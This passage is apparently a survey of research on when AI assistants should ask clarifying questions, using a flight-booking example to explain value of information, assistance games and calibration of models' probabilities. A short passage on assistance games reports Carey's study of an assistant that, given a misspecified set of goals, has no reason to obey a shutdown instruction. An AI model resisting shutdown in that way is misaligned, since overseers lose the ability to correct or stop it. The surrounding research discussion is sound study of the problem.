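| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Probability of H1 afterwards | Best flight | Expected utility |
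|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Price" | 0.58 | 0.93 | A | 9.45 |
| "Stops" | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | 8.86 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 9.2, so the question is now worth 2.2. If the answer were right only 60% of the time, the question would be worth 0.28. Hearing "stops" would then leave H1 and H2 equally likely, so the assistant would book C, as it would have done without asking.

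An answer can't have negative value if the assistant updates its belief correctly and has the same flights to choose from afterwards, because the assistant can always ignore what it hears. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof. Asking can still be a bad idea because reading and answering a question takes time and effort, which we call c. The assistant should subtract c from each question's value of information, ask the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise act.

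The question that would reduce uncertainty the most is not always the most useful one to ask. Suppose the assistant also thinks the traveller is equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat. Asking about seats would resolve one bit of uncertainty, slightly more than the 0.97 bits from asking about price and stops. But if all three flights have both kinds of seat available, the answer would not affect which flight to book, so the question has no value for that decision.

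### When to ask, commit or compromise

The assistant's probability for H1 won't always be 0.6, so call it p, and assume truthful answers again. Flight A is then worth 2 + 8p, flight B is worth 10 − 8p and flight C is worth 7. When A is the best of the three, the value of information is 10 − (2 + 8p), or 8(1 − p). Asking subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome, so it is worthwhile when 8(1 − p) exceeds 1, which means p is below 0.875. The same reasoning for flight B gives a lower limit of 0.125. When C is the best, the value of information is always 3.

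| Probability of H1 | Question costs 1 | Question costs 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Commit to B | Commit to B |
| 0.125 to 0.375 | Ask | Commit to B |
| 0.375 to 0.625 | Ask | Compromise on C |
| 0.625 to 0.875 | Ask | Commit to A |
| Above 0.875 | Commit to A | Commit to A |

If the penalty for asking is 3.5, the assistant never asks, because no answer is worth more than 3. It chooses the compromise when it is very unsure and its best guess otherwise.

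Neither column contains all three responses, but only because C is equally good under both hypotheses. If C were worth 8 under H1 and 6 under H2, and asking a question subtracted 2.8, the assistant should book B when p is below 0.35, ask between 0.35 and 0.6, book C between 0.6 and about 0.67, and book A above that. It would then book C, the compromise, only in a narrow range where it leans towards H1 but not enough to risk A, and where C is good enough that asking isn't worthwhile. An option set is also a question, so the same calculation applies, with a deduction for the effort of reading it. A later section covers how to choose one.

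The figure of 3 can also be calculated from regret, the shortfall between the chosen action and the best action under the true preference. Flight C has a regret of 3 under either hypothesis. Flight A has no regret if H1 is true and a regret of 8 if H2 is true, for an expected regret of 3.2. The smallest expected regret is therefore 3, the same as the value of a truthful answer. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to model when people ask each other for clarification.

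In their first experiment, 125 people read scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The participants could list every drink, list only the alcoholic or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. These are close to hedging, committing and asking. When the menu was short, participants who had no idea what the customer wanted were more likely to list everything than those who had a good idea. When the menu was long, the same uncertainty made them more likely to ask. So people seem to hedge when hedging takes little effort and ask when it takes more, much as the assistant does in the table.

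### Why stakes matter

Suppose the traveller is flying to a job interview and every utility in the flight table is ten times as large. The value of information rises from 3 to 30, but the question takes no longer to read. If asking lowers utility by 3.5, the assistant should never ask about the ordinary trip, but it should ask about the interview trip whenever p is between about 0.04 and 0.96.

Many systems ask whenever their uncertainty passes a fixed threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model rate from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open, and ask a question if the rating reaches a set level. In *CLAIM* (2026), several language models answer the same query, and the system decides whether to ask for clarification based on how much their answers differ in meaning. In both designs, uncertainty about the request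 triggers the question, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

An assistant that asks whenever its confidence is below 0.8 would get both trips wrong. On the ordinary trip, with p at 0.6, it would ask a question that costs 3.5 but is worth only 3. On the interview trip, with p at 0.9, it would book A without asking, although a question costing 3.5 would be worth 8. Each kind of trip could have its own threshold, but setting it correctly would take the same information about stakes and costs as the full calculation.

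People take some account of stakes, though perhaps less than they should. In the second experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 120 participants imagined following instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to respond in various ways. With two cabinets instead of one, the rating for a clarifying question rose by about 20 points. It didn't rise further with three, even though a guess is then more likely to be wrong. Making mistakes more serious, as when the instruction was to break down a door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. Because participants only imagined these situations, their ratings are weak evidence of how often people would actually ask.

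### Tests with language models

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the calculation into a procedure that a language model can follow without extra training. The model assigns a probability to each hypothesis and considers a small set of questions. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each hypothesis, re-estimates the probabilities after each possible answer and works out how good its best action would then be. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, updates its probabilities and repeats the process. It acts when no question has a positive net value or when it reaches its question limit.

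The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The first was a game of 20 Questions with 100 possible animals and a reward of 1 for a correct guess, and the second was a diagnosis among 15 diseases with a reward of 10. The third used flight choices that Lin and colleagues collected, and the fourth was online shopping with details removed from the request, such as "buy a t-shirt" without a size or colour. The alternatives were to ask nothing, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model decide when its confidence was high enough, and to ask until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

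Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 on the animal and medical games combined using the method, and 11.49 using the best confidence threshold. In the flight task, the method earned a reward of 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions. Always asking four questions earned the same reward, and asking none earned 0.17.

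One medical case shows how the method handles stakes. After nine questions, GPT-4.1 was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome. A 90% confidence threshold would have ended the questioning there, with the wrong diagnosis. But the estimated value of another question was still 0.70, well above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so the model kept asking and correctly diagnosed constipation. In an animal game, the model stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed alpaca at 55% confidence, while the threshold method took until question 17 to reach the same answer. The researchers chose these two games to illustrate how the method works, so they don't show how often it helps.

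The count of 18 out of 20 seems to treat near-ties as matches. In the condition where GPT-4.1 scored 14.14, a fixed schedule of 20 questions about every animal and 10 about every patient scored 14.40. This is unsurprising when the penalty per question is close to zero, and the fixed schedule did much worse when the penalty was 0.05.

The results at higher penalties for asking are more troubling. With Gemini on the same games, the method had its largest lead, 1.36 points, when the penalty per question was 0.05. At a penalty of 0.10, it fell 0.90 points behind the best confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 for never asking. With an exact calculation, the method would not average below 0, because it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty. Gemini must have overestimated the value of the answers.

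Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a similar method, REVOIR, in which the model writes its own hypotheses and questions. In a simulated household, an agent had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask useful questions, and did so with roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. Since free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker, this gain probably comes from how REVOIR uses the answers and chooses its plans rather than from asking fewer questions.

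### What the calculation assumes

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a confidence threshold, but someone still has to decide that a correct diagnosis is worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal, and that each question carries a penalty of 0.05. In the experiments, the rules of the game set these numbers. A real assistant would have to estimate them, and a traveller could hardly say how many units of flight quality they would give up to avoid reading a message.

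The experiments also applied the same penalty to every question. The tenth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first, and a question during a meeting more than one over breakfast. The formula can use penalties that vary in this way if someone supplies them, and a later section reports what researchers have measured. REVOIR varies the penalty to a small extent by letting users set how many words they are willing to read and write per message and penalizing longer messages more.

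Dong and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by using preset actions and questions with a short list of possible answers, so the assistant can work through every answer in advance. It can't do this for an open question such as "What matters to you on this trip?", because the traveller might mention a bad knee, a fear of small planes or a sister who lives near the hub. Open questions are valuable partly because they can bring up answers the assistant did not think of, but it can't include those answers in the average.

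Both methods also compare only acting now with asking one question and then acting, so they can undervalue questions that are useful only together. Suppose an assistant is booking either flight D or flight E for a traveller whose colleague is on one of them. It doesn't know which flight the colleague is on or whether the traveller wants to join or avoid them, and all four combinations are equally likely. The right flight is worth 10 and the wrong one 2, so a guess is worth 6 on average. Neither answer alone improves on that guess, so each question has a value of zero and the assistant books at random. Asking both questions would guarantee the right flight. If each question reduced the value by 1, the result would be worth 8 instead of 6.

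Looking two steps ahead would fix this example, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly with each step. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, show that the extra step can be worth computing when an assistant learns from how a user responds to its proposals. In their model, the chance that a user accepts a change, such as an edit to a document or a piece of code, is

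$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\kappa[\Delta V - \rho\,g(d)]\big)$$

where ΔV is how much the change improves things for the user, d is its size and g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to check. The number ρ describes how much that difficulty puts the user off, κ describes how decisively the user responds, and σ turns the result into a probability.

Learning ρ helps the assistant choose the right size for later proposals. Tiny and enormous edits both reveal little about ρ, because nearly anyone can check a tiny edit and nearly everyone rejects an enormous one. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative size is always one the user will probably reject. In their illustration, the user accepts a change of size 2 half the time, but the most informative size is about 3, which the user accepts only about one time in six. An assistant that plans for immediate acceptance would never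 try a change of that size. In simulations, their two-step planner did better than one-step planners when the difficulty of checking was the main obstacle.

The assistant's probabilities may also be wrong, which can make every later step wrong too; the next section examines how well models estimate them.

### When the user can correct a mistake

So far a booking has been final. If the traveller can cancel for free, the assistant can book A first and let the traveller object. With a probability of 0.6 the booking is right. Otherwise the traveller has to write back, at some cost k, and the assistant switches to B. The expected value is

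$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (10 - k) = 10 - 0.4k$$

Asking first is worth 9, after subtracting 1 for the burden of answering. Acting first is better whenever the burden of a correction is less than 2.5, because the traveller has to make one only 40% of the time. The compromise is much less appealing here because its purpose was to limit the damage from a booking that nobody could change.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into REVOIR and tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user who could either correct a wrong answer or accept it. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR was the only method that used fewer questions and corrections in total once corrections were possible. A variant that asked whichever question reduced uncertainty the most was about as accurate (0.58, against 0.57 for REVOIR) but needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation,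 compared with REVOIR's 3.6.

This works only if the traveller notices the mistake. Someone who reads "your flight is booked" and checks no further may not learn that the flight has a stop until they reach the airport, when the mistake is harder to correct. The simulated user checked every answer against a known intent, but most people read confirmation emails less carefully.

### Assistance games

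The user also acts, for example by correcting the assistant. Over a longer collaboration, the two take turns, and each learns from what the other does. Researchers model this as an assistance game, which Fern and colleagues introduced in 2014 as hidden-goal decision problems and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The user and the assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the user knows the reward function, so the assistant has to infer it from what the user does.

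If the assistant takes as given how a person would behave under each possible reward function, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state, here the person's preference, and acts on a belief about it instead. With h steps left, the value of taking action a in state s with belief b is

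$$Q_h(s, b, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{h-1}(s', b', a')\big]$$

where s' and b' are the next state and belief, R is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor.

This equation treats a question like any other action, with a small negative reward and a better belief as its result. In the flight example with γ = 1, asking has a reward of −1 and leads to a booking worth 10, for a total of 9, while booking C at once is worth 7. An assistant that maximises the total will therefore ask, even if nobody programmed it to ask questions.

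It will also wait when waiting is better. Suppose the traveller will fill in their calendar tonight, which will show whether they have time for a stop, and by morning every fare will have risen enough to take 0.5 off the value of the trip. Waiting is then worth 9.5, more than asking or booking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies an extreme version, in which the assistant will learn the true reward function at a certain time and can learn nothing before then, so it can only decide what to do in the meantime. A travel assistant might sensibly place a free hold on both flights.

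The difficulty is that computing an exact solution to a POMDP is feasible only for small problems, and most earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to a building game based on Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts to build it. The assistant can't see the blueprint, which could be any of more than 10^400 arrangements of blocks, but it can watch and help. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

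A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the house will look like and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to simulate possible moves and choose one. With a simulated person, this assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only 3%.

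Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people build a house with each kind of assistant. The participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They particularly liked how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

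That is good evidence that an assistant can handle enormous uncertainty about a goal by acting where it is fairly sure and watching where it isn't. The assistant could only move, place blocks, break them or do nothing, so the result is not evidence about clarifying questions. The researchers leave applying the approach to chatbots for future work. REVOIR is one such application, although it omits most of the long-range planning to make the calculation feasible.

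### The assumed human

In an assistance game, as in ordinary IRL, a wrong model of how people behave can undo the benefits. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human builder. Two assumed that people pursue their goal almost optimally, and these simulated builders finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The assistants trained with these near-optimal builders did worst when each assistant was paired with all eight simulated builders. The best assistant had trained with a model that combined imitation of real players with some planning.

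*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports a starker failure, in a setting where a person chooses repeatedly between options while still learning their payoffs. An assistant that assumes the person already knows what they like, and only occasionally chooses wrongly, can be worse than no assistant because it treats early experiments as evidence of a settled taste. Someone shopping for their first pair of hiking boots is similarly still learning what they like.

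Sometimes even a perfectly rational person can't get through to the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot helping to build one of two block shapes. At a certain point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second allows a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person is simply building, as in ordinary IRL, and would choose between equally good moves at random. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if the person wants the first shape. If the robot started with a probability of 0.25 for that shape, it moves up to

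$$\frac{0.25 \times 1}{0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4$$

which is still below one half, so it builds the second shape. A block on top would only have confirmed the robot's mistake. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below a third, nothing the person can do at this point will stop it from building the wrong one.

The remedy is for the robot to expect the person to be teaching it. A person who wanted the second shape and knew the robot was watching would put the block on top to avoid confusion. The robot can then treat a block at the side as a clear sign of the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a special class of games, one such move reveals the goal and leads to the best possible collaboration.

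Critics have objected that this makes the robot more sensitive to its model of the human, since many people aren't trying to teach it anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least becomes easier to steer, because a person who wants to redirect it has a move that works. That seems to be an advantage when the person knows how the robot interprets their moves. A person who doesn't may put a block at the side without thinking and find that the robot has taken it as an instruction.

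Theoretical guarantees for longer interactions also depend on what the person does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds while the person's preference changes. It gives efficient algorithms whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. But the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, choosing actions so that the assistant can learn what they mean, which people don't do when they book flights.

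The oldest of these objections is that the assistant's list of possible preferences may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines whether an assistant that is uncertain about its goal would obey an instruction to shut down. The assistant has a reason to obey as long as the instruction is evidence about what the person wants. Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes that reason.

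The same error can lead the assistant not to ask. Suppose the traveller refuses to fly with the airline that operates flight A, and the assistant considers only H1 and H2. Once it is sure that the traveller cares about price, it calculates that further questions have no value and books A.

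## How well models judge the probabilities the rule needs

The rule for choosing between the three responses takes the assistant's belief as given. Suppose 60% of travellers with this booking history care mainly about price, so the right probability for H1 is 0.6, but the assistant puts it at 0.9. If asking lowers the value of the outcome by 1, the assistant expects 9.2 from booking flight A and 9 from asking, so it books A. On average, booking A yields only 6.8, which is less than the 9 from asking and even the 7 from the compromise.

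The opposite error, underconfidence, does less harm here. An assistant that gives H1 a probability of 0.6 when 0.9 is right asks a question it could have skipped, and gets 9 instead of an expected 9.2. Some errors make no difference, because the assistant asks whenever its probability is between 0.125 and 0.875. For example, it still asks if it estimates 0.8 when 0.6 is right.

Underconfidence can be the worse mistake, though. If the penalty for asking is 2.9, an unnecessary question lowers the result by 2.1, from 9.2 to 7.1, while wrongly booking A loses only 0.3 compared with asking.

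### Measuring calibration

An assistant is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the things it predicts come true. Of all the travellers for whom it gives H1 a probability of 0.9, about 90% should care mainly about price. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins of similar probability and checks each bin:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

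Here N is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, conf(b) is their average probability and acc(b) is the share that came true. The Brier score does without bins and averages the squared error of each prediction:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

where p_i is the stated probability and y_i is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better for both measures.

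Suppose 12 of 20 travellers care mainly about price, and three assistants each judge all 20. The last column shows the result of applying the rule with a penalty of 1 per question.

| Probability given to H1 | ECE | Brier score | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for everyone | 0.30 | 0.33 | 6.8 |
| 0.6 for everyone | 0 | 0.24 | 9 |
| 0.9 for ten travellers (nine correctly), 0.3 for the other ten (three of whom want cheap flights) | 0 | 0.15 | 9.1 |

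The second assistant has a perfect ECE although it can't tell one traveller from another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any model that always states its average accuracy. The third assistant can tell travellers apart, which improves its Brier score. It also does better under the rule, because ten travellers no longer have to answer a question. That gain is only 0.1 here, but it would be 0.6 if each question cost 2.

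Exaggerating confidence also worsens a model's expected Brier score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models' stated confidence, uses the score because a model gets the best expected result only by reporting the probability it actually assigns. If the right probability is 0.6, a report of p has an expected score of 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is lowest, and so best, when p is 0.6. A score above 0.25 is worse than a model would get by always reporting 0.5, whatever the outcomes.

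### From comparisons to a belief

The earlier formula for noisy comparisons is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Developers of chatbots use it to train a reward model, a neural network that gives every possible reply a score. With β set to 1 and these scores in place of total rewards, the probability that a person prefers reply y to reply y' becomes

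$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

where x is the request, r is the score and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as likely as possible. If the reward model gives flight A a score of 1.2 and flight B a score of 0.8, it predicts that the traveller will choose A 60% of the time.

The two scores give the same 60% whether they are based on ten thousand comparisons or two. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, therefore puts a margin around each score and calculates the resulting range of probabilities. If both margins are 0.1, the probability that the traveller prefers A is between 55% and 65%. If both are 0.5, it is between 35% and 80%.

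One way to estimate the margin is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same data, each starting from different random settings. Their scores tend to differ mainly where the data don't settle the score, so the spread between them serves as the margin. But adding the same number to all of one model's scores can make the spread very large without changing any of that model's predictions. *RewardUQ* avoids this by training all the models to keep their scores centred near zero.

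A cheaper method keeps one language model fixed and treats only the last layer of the reward model as uncertain. The language model turns each reply into a list of features z, and the last layer multiplies them by weights to get the score. A Bayesian last layer keeps a bell-shaped distribution over these weights instead of a single best set. The margin is then

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

where H adds up the feature differences in every comparison so far, plus a term for the initial uncertainty.

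For example, suppose flights have only two features, cheap and non-stop, and in each of the five bookings the traveller chose a flight with both over a flight with neither. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, the uncertainty about that kind of choice falls from 1.41 to 0.43 after the five bookings. But the uncertainty about choosing between a cheap flight with a stop and an expensive non-stop one stays at 1.41 even after a hundred such bookings, as it should. This works only if the features represent price and stops separately.

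Keeping a full distribution over the weights of a large network is impractical because it needs a number for every pair of weights. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, first train the network briefly and find the few directions in which its weights moved most. They then keep a distribution over those directions alone and update it after each comparison. The system can draw many plausible reward models from this distribution without training each one. In continuous control tasks, the method matched or beat four common alternatives on calibration and on how much it learned per comparison, and it ran faster. However, these tasks involve judging how a simulated body should move, which is very different from judging a traveller's taste.

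*RewardUQ* offers a broader comparison for language, covering two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian last layer and dropout, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons between replies. No method was always best, and the starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian last layer did much better when the starting model had already learned to score replies.

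For the two models examined closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the calibration error stayed below 0.1 with every method. That is encouraging, but the researchers had first screened out settings with an error above 0.05 on separate data, so less careful tuning might do worse. Even an error of 0.1 can lead to the wrong choice. If the assistant estimates a probability of 0.9 when the true one is 0.8, it books flight A, which is worth 8.4 on average, when asking would have been worth 9. RewardBench also uses the same preferred reply for everyone in each comparison, so a good result there is no evidence that the model can predict what a particular person wants.

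### Ignorance, noise and disagreement

A prediction of 60% may mean that the system doesn't know what the traveller prefers. It may also mean that the traveller would choose A six times out of ten. *RewardUQ* separates these with a standard formula. If each plausible reward model θ predicts A with probability p_θ, the variance of the traveller's choice is

$$\text{Var}_\theta(p_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1 - p_\theta)\big]$$

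The first term is epistemic uncertainty, which more feedback can remove, and the second is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the choices themselves. If both members of a two-member ensemble predict 60%, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.24. If one predicts 90% and the other 30%, their average is still 60%, but the first term is 0.09 and the second is 0.15.

The assistant has more reason to ask when the members disagree, because the answer can show which one is right. When they agree on 60%, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the two flights are worth nearly the same to the traveller, so asking would gain little. That inference holds only if the traveller makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

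A reward model can also arrive at 60% by averaging over people with different preferences. Suppose six in ten travellers always take the cheap flight and the rest always take the non-stop one. A model that uses the same scores for everybody learns a gap of 0.4 between the two flights and predicts 60%, which is perfectly calibrated across the population. But that gap represents a slight preference for cheap flights, which none of these travellers has. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who wants formal replies and another who wants casual ones. The shared scores for the two styles come out about equal and suit neither user.

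The shared 60% is still a sensible starting belief about a new traveller, but it becomes a problem once the traveller says something. An assistant with separate hypotheses can move H1 from 0.6 to nearly 1 after one sincere answer, whereas one more answer barely changes a single score learned from a hundred thousand comparisons.

*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) checks calibration within groups of judgments that reflect the same values. For each group, it plots how often an outcome occurred against the predicted probability and fits a line. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the model is overconfident. The paper gives each group its own learned representation and, in comparisons of chatbot replies, a separate setting for how decisively the group's members choose.

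| Data | Training | Average slope | Spread of slopes between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments, ten groups | Majority labels only | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Moral judgments, ten groups | Separate value groups | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | Majority labels only | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | Separate value groups | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Training on majority labels made the model severely overconfident in the moral judgments, because those labels removed the evidence that people disagree. The improvement for chatbot replies was smaller, and accuracy rose only from 61% to 64%. More importantly for an assistant, the model is told which value group each judgment belongs to, even during testing, whereas an assistant with a new user still has to find this out. The method shows that good calibration within groups is possible once the group is known, which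 is useful if the assistant can identify the group by asking a question.

### Probabilities from a language model

A general-purpose assistant usually has no separate reward model, so its estimate of what the user prefers has to come from the language model itself. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probability a model assigns to the words it writes, the confidence it states when asked, and signals in its behaviour. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another. Dong and colleagues, whose method follows the value-of-information rule, used stated confidence. They gave the model a user's earlier flight choices and asked it to estimate the probability of each possible preference about a feature.

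*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a model compare 490 pairs of replies, and stated probabilities did better than probabilities taken from the model's output. When predictions were grouped into bins, the average gap between predicted and actual results was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for the others. The stated probabilities were still too high in some bins. Where they averaged 0.69, the favoured reply won only 46% of the time. Where they averaged 0.88, it won 76%, and an assistant with that error would book flight A without asking and get about 8.1 instead of 9.

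How a model is asked for a probability also affects how accurate its answer is. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models mostly state confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each reduced the error. In the traveller's case, that would mean asking the model for the probabilities of H1, H2 and "something else" instead of asking how sure it is about H1.

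A good starting belief can also go wrong as the conversation continues. *BED-LLM* (2025), which uses language models to choose informative questions, reports that when earlier questions and answers are only included in the prompt, the model's beliefs often contradict them. The traveller might say that stops matter most, and the model might still give H1 a high probability. A simple check is to discard any hypothesis that conflicts with an earlier answer, although people sometimes contradict themselves or answer by mistake.

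### Two meanings, or missing knowledge

A system can put the same request to the model several times and look at how the answers vary, instead of asking it for a number. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called belief-augmented generation. The model produces ten answers to a question, then sees all ten in a new prompt and decides whether to answer, ask for clarification or say that it doesn't know. It has reason to ask if the answers address different readings of the question, and to abstain if they contradict each other on the facts.

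The researchers tested six models on 1,832 real search questions, some of them ambiguous, and used another language model to play the user. Without the method, the models asked for clarification or abstained on only about 3% of questions. With the method, and with the best of three prompts for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. This figure excludes questions on which a model abstained, and for the two Qwen models most of the gain came from abstaining. The method therefore helped models identify when they were likely to be wrong, but this doesn't show that they could identify why.

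Models often confused the two reasons. Of the questions on which Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for clarification, 64% were ambiguous, compared with 54% of those it answered directly. Models sometimes attributed their own errors to ambiguities that didn't exist. If the ten answers named different actors for the same film role, a model might suggest that the film had several adaptations when it had only one, and a user asked to choose between them couldn't give a useful answer.

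A travel assistant could make the same mistake by assuming that the probability of H1 is 0.6 because six of its ten draft answers recommend flight A. The drafts may differ because some put price first and others convenience, or because the model keeps getting the baggage fees wrong. The reasons in the drafts are more informative than the count. "A, because it is cheapest" and "B, because it is non-stop" suggest that the user's preference is unsettled, whereas two different prices for flight A suggest that the model is missing a fact.

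Baan and colleagues sampled each model's answers again after the simulated user had clarified the question. The variation between answers fell by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but by less than 2% for OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. The clarification didn't help the smaller model much, probably because it couldn't answer either version of the question correctly.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into its definition of ambiguity. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The paper calls this world ambiguity, because both answers are correct regardless of what any model knows. Model ambiguity covers only the answers that a particular model can give, so the question is ambiguous for a model that knows both films but not for one that knows only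 the later film.

The CircleClar method first asks the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question to which only that answer is correct, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" The model then answers that question afresh, and the method keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The system should abstain if no answers remain, give the answer if one remains, and ask if several remain.

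In 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, CircleClar was better than the alternative methods at recovering the answers the model had learned. It was also the best method overall for deciding whether to answer, ask or abstain. Belief-augmented generation usually did little better than always choosing the same response. CircleClar's advantage was larger for small models, because larger models could often list the possible answers correctly in one attempt, which left fewer wrong answers for CircleClar's check to remove.

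The rule about when to ask seems right if the aim is to avoid questions whose answers the model couldn't use. It works less well for someone who meant the 1967 film and gets a confident answer about the 2016 one. A model doesn't need to know both answers to say which film it has assumed. Similarly, an assistant that has only thought of H1 could mention that it chose the flight for its price, so that the traveller can object.

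CircleClar also produces a list without probabilities. It could show that H1 and H2 are both possible, but the choice between booking A and asking depends on whether H1's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Because it checks answers against the model's own knowledge, it will also miss errors the model repeats consistently.

### Predictions about individual users

Most of this evidence concerns factual questions or the preferences of people in general. Few studies have directly tested whether a model's probabilities about an individual user are accurate, and their results don't support much confidence in those probabilities.

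Lee and colleagues provide one of the closest. Their system learns a small number of preference styles from many users, such as a liking for concise or formal replies. From a few of a new user's earlier choices, it estimates how much each style applies and how certain that estimate is. When the styles disagree about which reply is better, it moves its prediction towards 50%:

$$P = \sigma\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

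Here μ is the average gap between the two replies' scores, and s² is the variance of that gap across the styles. An average gap of 2 gives a prediction of 88% if the gap is the same for every style, but 73% if s² is 8.

They compared this with a single reward model for everyone. On PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots, the calibration error fell from 0.084 to 0.027. But accuracy rose only from 60% to 62%, and the Brier score fell only from 0.240 to 0.224, still close to the 0.25 that a model would get by always predicting 0.5. The system's probabilities reflected its uncertainty about each user much better, though its predictions of what users wanted were only slightly more accurate. Better calibration still helps the rule, because an assistant will ask when its probabilities show that it is unsure.

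The result doesn't hold on a dataset of summaries with 150 training comparisons per user, where the personalised system's calibration error was slightly higher than the shared model's (0.122 against 0.116). The measure also pools the predictions for all users, so overconfidence about some can cancel underconfidence about others. PRISM averages only 5.7 conversations per user, far too few to check calibration for each person separately.

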